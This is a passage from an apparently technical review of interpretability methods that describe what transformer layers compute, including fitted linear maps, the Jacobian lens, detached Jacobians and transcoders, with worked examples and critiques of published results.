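Because the score involves a square root, 74% corresponds to at most about 55% of the update's squared size, the scale used for explained variance. The true share could be lower, since the score doesn't measure whether the predicted update has the right length, and a prediction pointing in exactly the opposite direction would still get full marks. Oskin reports that the ordinary $R^2$ on held-out positions was positive at every layer, so the maps do have some predictive value. "Up to about half" is a safer summary than "three quarters", and it is still a lot for a rule that never changes with the input.

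Most of the predictable part is rotation. When Oskin allowed only maps that preserve all lengths and angles, the median score was 63%. Letting the map also stretch and skew the space typically added 11 percentage points, but it added 35 in the first layer. In a variant of the model with a different nonlinearity, the full map scored 79% and the rotation 66%, and the full map's gain over the rotation in the first layer was 50 points. Oskin also finds that the bottom two layers move information about the input token away from the direction in which its embedding stored it, which fits with the greater stretching and skewing in the first layer.

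We can think of the rotation as changing the coordinates and leaving the content alone. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares it to turning a whole Rubik's cube to get a better view before twisting one of its faces. The paper studies how a model proves logical statements by rotating the states of different layers into alignment and treating the remaining change as the reasoning. But it assumes that the deductive steps are nonlinear, and Oskin's measurements don't establish this either.

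A good linear fit doesn't show that the layer contains a linear part. If a single ReLU neuron's inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the best straight line through its outputs has slope ½ and explains about 73% of their variance. But the neuron has no separate linear mechanism that produces this 73%, and the line misses the most important thing the neuron does, which is to output zero for every negative input.

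Oskin also tested the maps by replacing one layer's output with the map's prediction at the position where the model was about to predict a token. The rest of the model ran normally, and the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases. To interpret this number, we would need to know how often the model would choose the same token if the layer were skipped. This could happen often, since Razzhigaev and colleagues removed a few of the most linear layers from a model without much damage.

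The maps did much worse when they replaced all the layers at a position, and gave the right token for only about a quarter of predictions. For the remaining predictions, Oskin searched for components whose real outputs would restore the token when added back. A median of 18 out of 46,080 components was enough, but the search was guided by the right answer. With zeros in place of the maps, the same search needed 16. The linear part therefore helped little in selecting the token, which supports Oskin's view that much of it maintains the residual stream. His tests cover only fairly confident predictions, and the model always ran normally at the other positions.

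### Training autoencoders on the remainder

If a fixed map can predict much of a state, a sparse autoencoder trained on the whole state will spend many of its features on information from earlier layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove that information first. They choose a few layers, fit an affine map from each chosen layer to the next, and train the later autoencoder only on the part that the map fails to predict:

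$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \big(A_m h^{(m)} + c_m\big)$$

To reconstruct the full state, they apply the map to their reconstruction of the earlier state and add the autoencoder's output $\hat r$:

$$\hat h^{(m+1)} = A_m\hat h^{(m)} + c_m + \hat r^{(m+1)}$$

They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, and on Gemma-2-9B, at layers spaced four, six or eight apart. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, of which $k$ could be active at once. They compared these dictionaries with ordinary autoencoders trained on the full states at the same layers.

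| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the full state explained (Pythia) | 82.3–90.2% | 78.0–86.4% |
| Increase in loss with all chosen layers replaced in one run (Gemma) | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that reads five features (Pythia, $k = 40$) | 84.9% | 87.9% |

ReSAEs reproduced the states less accurately than ordinary autoencoders, but the model predicted text better when it ran on the ReSAE reconstructions. The loss is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. Pythia's original loss was 2.260. When each autoencoder received states from an unmodified run, ReSAEs with 320 active features raised the loss to 2.398, and ReSAEs gave a lower loss than ordinary autoencoders at every $k$. So explained variance is a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves the information the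 model uses.

The result was different when the replacements ran in sequence on Pythia, so that later autoencoders received states that earlier ones had altered. Ordinary autoencoders did better with few active features, and ReSAEs overtook them only at $k = 160$ and above. Poduval and colleagues attribute this to capacity, saying that the chain of affine maps can't restore what a very sparse code misses. Ordinary autoencoders also did better in all eight settings of a test that deletes the features for a misleading attribute and checks whether a classifier stops relying on that attribute while keeping the information it needs.

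The comparison is slightly uneven, because a ReSAE reconstruction at layer 18 uses active features from all four dictionaries, while an ordinary autoencoder uses only its own $k$ active features. More importantly, the remainder differs from what the layers computed. The ReLU neuron above outputs $x/2 + |x|/2$. The affine fit removes $x/2$ and leaves $|x|/2$, apart from a constant. This remainder is just as large at $x = -2$ as at $x = 2$, although the neuron outputs zero at $x = -2$. A dictionary trained on the remainder could learn a feature for "far from zero" that corresponds to nothing in the network.

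### Matching features across layers

With a dictionary for each layer, one can also separate old from new by looking for the same feature before and after the layer. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs the features of two layers one to one by comparing the autoencoders' weights, without running any text through the model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement and added dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs. Let $f$ be the direction of a feature in the outgoing state, and let $d_k^{(P)}$ be the directions in the dictionary for some earlier place $P$, all of length one. The similarity score is

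$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\ f\cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

The dot product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so a score of 1 means the dictionary for $P$ contains the same direction. Laptev and colleagues use three such scores to infer a feature's origin, with a different cutoff for a "high" score at each layer.

| Match in the incoming state | Match in the attention or MLP output | Inferred origin |
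|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer carried the feature over |
| High | High | The feature existed and the layer processed it |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Similarity doesn't explain it |

Linking each feature to its best matches, one layer at a time, produces a flow graph that traces the feature back towards the start of the model. One of the graphs for Gemma 2 2B begins at a layer-24 feature for particle physics terms. In the model as a whole, fewer features after layer 18 appeared to come from an MLP alone, and more appeared to come from the incoming state.

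To test whether matches are causal, Laptev and colleagues looked for active features at layers 6, 12 and 18. They subtracted each feature's matched predecessor from the incoming state, the attention output or the MLP output, and checked whether the later feature switched off. Subtracting the best match deactivated the feature much more often than subtracting a random choice from the top five. But the residual stream is a sum, so addition alone would produce close to the same result. If we subtract a direction from the incoming state, the outgoing state will lack it too unless the layer adds it back. Subtracting it from the MLP output also removes it from the outgoing state. The test can therefore confirm which route a feature arrived by, but not what made the MLP produce it.

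The matching method can show that a feature persisted, or which block wrote it, but not what function produced a new one. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ each have strength 0 or 1, and an MLP neuron adds a new direction $t$, at right angles to both. If the neuron computes ReLU($a+b-1$), it adds $t$ only when both features are present. If it computes ReLU($a-b$), it adds $t$ only when $a$ is present without $b$. The method gives the same result in both cases, a new feature from the MLP, because it compares only the directions that parts of the model add to the stream. The rule for when to add $t$ depends on the neuron's input weights and nonlinearity, which the method doesn't compare.

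Such combinations seem to occur. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which links features by how their activity correlates, found that many features pass through from one layer to the next, but some groups behave like AND or OR gates.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how much matching features by cosine similarity misses. They looked for triples in which a feature of the incoming state and a feature of the MLP's output together predict a feature of the outgoing state. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the outgoing feature changed by at least two standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples met this threshold. In 88% of them, neither the incoming feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with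 the outgoing feature. With a cutoff of 0.4, the figure was 62%.

Of the triples whose MLP feature closely matched the outgoing feature, 70% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Matching also did better in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, where 53.6% of the strong triples fell below the 0.7 similarity cutoff. The triples still don't provide a function, because they show which features a new feature is built from but not how its strength depends on theirs.

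### One average map from a layer to the output

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also assign one fixed matrix to each layer, but they obtain it from derivatives instead of a least-squares fit. For one prompt, the Jacobian records how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final state at position $t'$. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages it:

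$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t' \ge t$. To interpret a state $h$, one computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h))$ and lists the top tokens. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the copying, the J-lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers, "seven" at later ones, and the next piece of the sentence at the last few. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate results and show the output instead, as expected from its training. But the J-lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form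 can express only concepts that correspond to a single token.

The J-lens gives another example of why variance is a poor measure of importance. Gurnee and colleagues took the model's vectors for various concepts and approximated each with 16 directions from the lens. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and tried to change its answer by swapping one concept for another. Swapping only the approximation put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest of the vector. The approximation was likely to have some advantage, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words.

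The J-lens has a more basic limitation for studying a single layer, which is that it describes the average effect of all the remaining layers together. Comparing $J_\ell$ with $J_{\ell+1}$ can't recover layer $\ell$'s own map, because the Jacobians of successive layers multiply on any one prompt, but the average of their products generally differs from the product of their averages.

Averaging can also erase a function completely. The two-neuron layer that computes $|x|$ has derivative 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. If both are equally common, the average is zero, which wrongly suggests that the layer ignores its input. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which effects survive. For a direction $v$ of length one,

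$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final states. The factor $\rho_\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. The lens gives more weight to directions such as one for a document's topic, which affects many later words in a similar way. It gives less weight to directions whose effect depends on context, for instance on whether the prompt includes the statement that today is opposite day. None of the three factors depends on how much variance a direction explains.

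The average Jacobian and the least-squares matrix would be equal if states followed a normal distribution, and Yan and colleagues (2026) used this to interpret the J-lens as an approximate least-squares map. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from normal, with a few values vastly larger than the rest. The average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ greatly even in one dimension. If the inputs are always −1 or 1, the function $x^3$ equals $x$ at both, so least squares gives a slope of 1, but the derivative of $x^3$ is 3 at both points.

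*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that averages over fewer states at a time. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these Jacobians using a set of weights. With more clusters, each matrix would describe a narrower range of states more accurately, and in the limit every input would have its own linear map.

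## Exact linear maps for a single input

If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLU neurons, nobody has to fit a separate linear map for each input, because the weights already supply one. For a given state $h$, let $S$ be the set of active neurons, those whose input is above zero. The other neurons output zero and drop out of the MLP formula, while the active ones pass their numbers on unchanged. With $b_u$ for each neuron's constant offset, this leaves

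$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_{u\in S}\big(h\cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}+b_u\big)\,w_u^{\mathrm{out}}=A_S\,h+c_S$$

The matrix $A_S$ and the vector $c_S$ depend only on which neurons are active, so every state with the same active neurons gets the same affine map. These states form a region with flat sides, because neuron $u$ switches on or off at the flat surface $h\cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}+b_u=0$. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so a stack of ReLU layers also divides its inputs into regions and is exactly affine on each.

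The two-neuron layer that computes $|x|$ has two regions, and its slopes of +1 and −1 and the boundary at zero describe it completely. A layer with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns of activity. Many are geometrically impossible, but a layer with thousands of neurons still has far too many to list.

### What the ordinary Jacobian gives

The Jacobian $J(h)$ of a single layer $F$, its matrix of derivatives at $h$, predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$ to the state:

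$$F(h+\delta)\approx F(h)+J(h)\,\delta$$

In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is $A_S$, and the prediction is exact as long as the change keeps the input in the same region. In other layers the prediction is only approximate, and researchers use the Jacobian mainly to measure sensitivity. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) takes the Jacobian from each input token's embedding to the model's final state and ranks the tokens by how much a small change to each could alter the model's prediction. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B's prediction that a person was "liberal" was most sensitive to the token "Columbia".

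How small the change has to be depends on the layer. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, tested this for attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model uses RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, some much faster than others. They changed the positions attached to some tokens and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. In a middle band of coordinates, a shift of 16 positions rotated the pairs by at most 0.14 radians, and the Jacobian's predictions had about 94% less error than predicting no change. For a shift of 128 positions, or up to 1.1 radians, the Jacobian's average error was 0.016–0.028, while the effects averaged only 0.028–0.039.

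In some networks, the Jacobian also reproduces the output itself. If a ReLU network has no offsets, doubling its input doubles its output, and more generally $F(ch)=cF(h)$ for any positive $c$. Taking the derivative of both sides with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$J(h)\,h=F(h)$$

At $x=-2$, for example, the $|x|$ layer has slope −1, and −1 times −2 is the correct output, 2.

Transformers don't scale in this way. Normalisation is the clearest case, because doubling a state leaves the normalised state unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The derivative along the state's own direction is therefore zero. For an attention or MLP block together with the normalisation step before it, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the incoming states gives zero, whatever the block outputs.

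### Freezing the nonlinear factors

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, restores the property by changing which derivatives to take. He observes that every operation in many current transformers has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. If we compute $A$ at the given input $x^*$ and then treat it as a constant, the operation becomes $A(x^*)\,x$, which is linear in $x$.

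For example, many recent models replace ReLU with the activation function SiLU, defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x=2$, the factor $\sigma(2)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Golden's method holds this factor fixed at 0.881. The ordinary derivative at 2 is 1.091 because it also includes the effect of $\sigma$ changing with $x$.

| Rule, with constants taken at $x=2$ | Result at $x=2$ | Result at $x=1$ |
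|---|---|---|
| SiLU itself | 1.762 | 0.731 |
| Frozen coefficient, $0.881x$ | 1.762 | 0.881 |
| Ordinary derivative as a coefficient, $1.091x$ | 2.18 | 1.091 |
| Ordinary derivative from the known output, $1.762+1.091(x-2)$ | 1.762 | 0.671 |

The frozen coefficient gives the exact output at 2 but too high a value at 1. The last row uses the ordinary derivative to predict the change from a known output, which is more accurate than using the frozen coefficient. The frozen coefficient is therefore suitable for writing the present output as a multiple of the input, but not for predicting what happens if the input changes.

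The same treatment works for the other nonlinear parts of the model:

| Part | Frozen at its value for $x^*$ | Still free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The divisor | The state |
| SiLU | $\sigma(x)$ | $x$ |
| Gated MLP, $\mathrm{SiLU}(Wx)\otimes Zx$ | All of $\mathrm{SiLU}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| Attention | The weight on each position | The states at those positions |

In a gated MLP, $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden's earlier version of the paper, explains this case. Freezing $\sigma$ alone would not be enough, because that would leave a product of two quantities that both depend on $x$.

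In practice, Golden runs the model normally and instructs the software that computes derivatives to treat the frozen values as constants. The result is the "detached Jacobian", $J^+$. It consists of one matrix for each input token, and for a prompt with embeddings $x_0^*,\dots,x_k^*$ it satisfies

$$y^*=\sum_{i=0}^{k}J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

where $y^*$ is the final state. The equation is exact because each frozen value is the one the model would have used anyway. It also needs the linear steps to have no offsets, as in many open models. Offsets would add a constant vector.

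Each layer has its own frozen map. For a single-token prompt, the map for the whole network is the product of one matrix per layer. In longer prompts, attention also carries information between positions, so we join the states at all positions into one long vector and let $L_\ell$ be the matrix by which layer $\ell$ multiplies it. The first $n$ layers then multiply the embeddings by $L_n\cdots L_2L_1$. Because these matrices all come from the same run, their product is the exact map across those layers, unlike a product of the J-lens's averages.

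### Reconstruction and singular vectors

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and included Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model in an appendix. With 64-bit arithmetic, the reconstruction differed from the true final state by less than one part in $10^{13}$. The earlier version reported errors around $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic, as one would expect if rounding were the only source of error. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the true output.

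To interpret the matrices, Golden uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$J^+=\sum_k s_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

Each piece takes the input's component along a direction $v_k$, scales it by a strength $s_k$, and outputs the result along a direction $u_k$. The number of pieces that matter is roughly the stable rank, $\sum_k s_k^2/s_{\max}^2$. If the strengths are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.03. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen's matrices for later tokens had higher ranks than Llama's. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the cumulative map fell steadily with depth, although the stable rank of individual layers' maps had a large peak near the end.

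The measurements don't quite establish Golden's conclusion that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces" and that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. Each piece adds $s_k(v_k\cdot x)u_k$ to the output, so even a piece with a large $s_k$ contributes little if the input is nearly at right angles to $v_k$. Each matrix also applies to only one prompt, so a model could use just one direction on each prompt and still use thousands across all prompts.

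The directions often correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden converted the output directions $u_k$ to tokens and found candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first". The input directions $v_k$ corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. Qwen 3 14B continues the same prompt with "only". Its early layers gave directions that converted to unintelligible tokens, but words for bridges and roads appeared clearly by layer 25, and "only" became prominent later. Golden converts the output directions with the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, so the early tokens may be unintelligible because of the conversion rather than the layers.

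He compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on the 100 phrases and counted 38 for which Qwen's weaker directions included related words in other languages. For "The broken", those directions included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.

### Steering with a frozen map

Golden also used the matrices to steer models, that is, to push their output towards a chosen concept by editing a state during the run. He computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", and applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt. With $f_L$ for the normal state at layer $L$, the new state was

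$$\lambda f_L(x_{\text{new}})+(1-\lambda)\,J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}}$$

Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt "Here is a painting of the" with text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B described a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

Golden says this success shows that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. But he presents only these three examples, which he calls pilot results, and doesn't compare them with ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector to the state. The comparison matters because a matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends most inputs to nearly the same output direction, so multiplying by it may amount to adding a fixed vector. The experiment also uses the matrix on a different prompt from the one it was computed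 for, where the exact reconstruction no longer applies.

### How much an exact match proves

It is easy to find a matrix that is exact at one input. For any nonzero input $x^*$ and any output $y^*$, the matrix $y^*x^{*\top}/\lVert x^*\rVert^2$ maps $x^*$ to $y^*$, and building it requires no knowledge of the network. Golden's matrices are much better, because he builds them from the model's own weights and from values that occur in the run. Even so, the model doesn't determine them uniquely. Suppose a gated neuron computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$, so its output is 5.285. Golden's rule freezes $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ and gives $1.762\,b$. We could instead freeze $b$ and $\sigma(a)$, which gives $2.642\,a$. Both are exact at this input, but the first attributes the whole output to $b$ and the second to $a$.

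Attention allows a similar choice. Golden fixes the attention weights and lets the states that supply the information vary. Huang and colleagues instead fix those states and derive an exact matrix that multiplies the state at the position receiving the information. A related paper, *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026), checked such a reconstruction in layer 23 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and found a mean squared error of about $10^{-29}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper notes that this figure measures agreement between two algebraically equivalent calculations. The same is true of Golden's $10^{-13}$, which confirms that his algebra and programming are correct but doesn't show whether the matrices are a good explanation.

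*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image-generating model. It freezes the attention weights and the normalisation, replaces each MLP with a trained approximation, and adds back the approximation's error on the input being studied. The match on that input is therefore exact by definition, however poor the approximation is.

### Other inputs and the missing rule

Golden acknowledges the main limitation, which is that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which he computed it. He says it becomes extremely different even a short distance away. This is worse than a ReLU network, whose map holds throughout a region. He argues that a language model's inputs are discrete tokens, so there is no obvious need to know what happens between them. That is a fair reply for the embeddings of real prompts, but we also want to predict what a layer does after someone edits its state and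 what it does with the next prompt, and the detached Jacobian can't tell us either.

The description is also long. Llama 3.2 3B has states of 3,072 numbers, so accounting for one final state of an eight-token prompt takes about 75 million matrix entries. Computing them takes about 10 seconds. Golden has a faster method that finds only the leading singular vectors, and he proposes to apply it to many predictions and look for patterns. This would turn interpretability into what he calls the "difficult but tractable problem" of analysing many linear systems. But without a rule that connects the systems, the collection would resemble the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues warn about.

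Such a rule would be easier to find if a layer's maps changed little from input to input. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, cite Golden's work and report that a layer's ordinary Jacobians at different states are highly correlated. They rely on this to steer models with one Jacobian per layer, taken at the average state of a set of example prompts. They count the incoming state as part of a layer's output, so each Jacobian includes the identity matrix, which could explain some of the correlation. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) finds that as language models get larger, small linear models describe their local behaviour better.

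Over longer stretches of a model, the maps seem to vary more between inputs. Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open models, on prompts ranging from Wikipedia articles to Python code. The singular values of the average Jacobian looked quite different from those of individual Jacobians. Small differences between inputs can build up over many layers, so this doesn't contradict Skifstad and colleagues. Neither result concerns detached Jacobians, which may vary more or less than ordinary ones.

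Even if we had a frozen map for every input, we would still need to know why the frozen factors took the values they did. For the $|x|$ layer at $x=-2$, the exact map is "multiply by −1". All the layer does is choose between −1 and +1 based on the sign of $x$, and the map doesn't explain that choice. The omission is just as serious in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small. If we freeze the attention weights there, the map shows the Name Mover Heads copying "Mary" to the output, but it doesn't show how the S-Inhibition Heads influence where the Name Mover Heads attend, because that influence is already contained in the frozen weights.

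## Replacing an MLP with a sparse function of features

A frozen map reproduces what an MLP did on one input but leaves out the rule that switched the MLP's neurons on or off. A transcoder is meant to express that rule in terms of features. It is a second, wider MLP trained to produce the original's output from the same input while keeping nearly all of its own neurons at zero on any given token. Others had already proposed the idea when *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) turned it into a method for tracing circuits.

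For an MLP input $x$, the transcoder computes

$$z(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each neuron of the transcoder counts as a feature. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector (column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

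$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have the same architecture as a transcoder and the same penalty on active features, and differ only in being trained to reproduce its input instead of the MLP's output. An SAE feature therefore describes part of a state, while a transcoder feature is a small rule about what the layer does. If the input points far enough along one direction, the layer adds a certain amount of another.

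Suppose features $a$ and $b$ each have strength 0 or 1, and an MLP neuron computes ReLU($a+b-1.5$), so it responds only when both are present. With an SAE on each side of the MLP, a researcher can measure how a small change in $a$ affects the result. When $a$ is present, this effect is 0 if $b$ is absent and 1 if $b$ is present, so no single number describes the connection. A transcoder feature with weight 1 on both $a$ and $b$ and an offset of −1.5 represents the condition for every input.

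Dunefsky and colleagues give a more realistic case. Suppose patching shows that on one input, a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. We still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later one isn't.

Transcoder features don't seem harder to understand than SAE features. The researchers examined 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions about as well as, or better than, SAEs with a similar number of active features. The researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. However, the SAEs' task was easier,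 since they received the MLP's output and only had to reproduce it.

### Activations and fixed weights

If every MLP has a transcoder, the direct effect of an earlier feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i\cdot e_j\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The first factor depends on the input. The second is a fixed number, which anyone can compute from the transcoders' weights without running the model.

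For example, let the fixed weight be 0.5 and the later feature's offset −1, and suppose nothing else affects the later feature. When the earlier feature has activation 4, it contributes 2, and the later feature's activation is 2 − 1 = 1. When the earlier feature has activation 1, it contributes 0.5, the sum is −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 0. The same weight and offset predict the later feature's activation for any other activation of the earlier one. SAEs on either side of an MLP can't provide such a weight.

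The formula covers only the direct route through the residual stream. It also leaves out normalisation. Features at other positions can contribute through an attention head, and Dunefsky and colleagues write the contribution of position $s$ to feature $j$ at position $t$ as

$$\alpha_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^\top e_j\big)\cdot x_s$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix for passing information along, $x_s$ is the state at position $s$, and $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight. Unlike the matrix, the attention weight varies, and the formula includes its value without showing how it is computed.

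A fixed weight can be informative by itself. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding shows which tokens would directly activate it. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, the researchers could infer that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames before looking at any example text.

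### Adding a linear route

A transcoder with 32 active features can respond to a small change in its input in at most 32 independent directions. A real MLP can respond in many more, because far more of its neurons are active. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, deal with this by adding a matrix that is always on. Their skip transcoder computes

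$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x+b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features and removes the need for a sparsity penalty. The researchers compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output. They measured how much the model's loss rose when the output of each replaced the MLP's output. They also used a "fuzzing" score, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and a language model then judges whether highlighted words fit that explanation.

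| Model | Active features | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 0.73% | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 0.59% | 71.8% | 86.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | 0.43% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | 1.00% | 77.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | 0.53% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

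The skip matrix accounts for much of this. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, a transcoder without it had nearly the same fuzzing score, 85.4%, but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did.

Part of the improvement comes from moving work into a matrix that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ to future work. The matrix also makes the features themselves ambiguous, since for every number $x$

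$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

If the original neuron responds to positive inputs, a skip transcoder can match it exactly in two ways. It can use a feature for positive inputs with no skip term, or a feature for negative inputs with a skip term of $x$. A researcher who looks only at the features would draw opposite conclusions about which inputs the neuron responds to.

### Features that write to several layers

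Information in the residual stream can fade as later blocks add larger and larger vectors, so the model may have to strengthen it repeatedly to preserve it. If each layer has its own transcoder, the transcoders then learn nearly the same feature many times. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a chain of seven steps on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in which every feature represented Copenhagen.

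Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of the whole chain. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed output of the MLP at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The vector $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$, and training minimises

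$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty discourages features from switching on at all but adds little for making an active feature stronger.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features, 235 of them active, had an error of 21.7%. Larger CLTs had lower errors without more active features.

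CLTs also shorten the chains of influence. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But this shortening can hide steps in the model's computation. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and the CLT's graph didn't. If the model does work that way, the CLT produces the right output through different steps from the model's.

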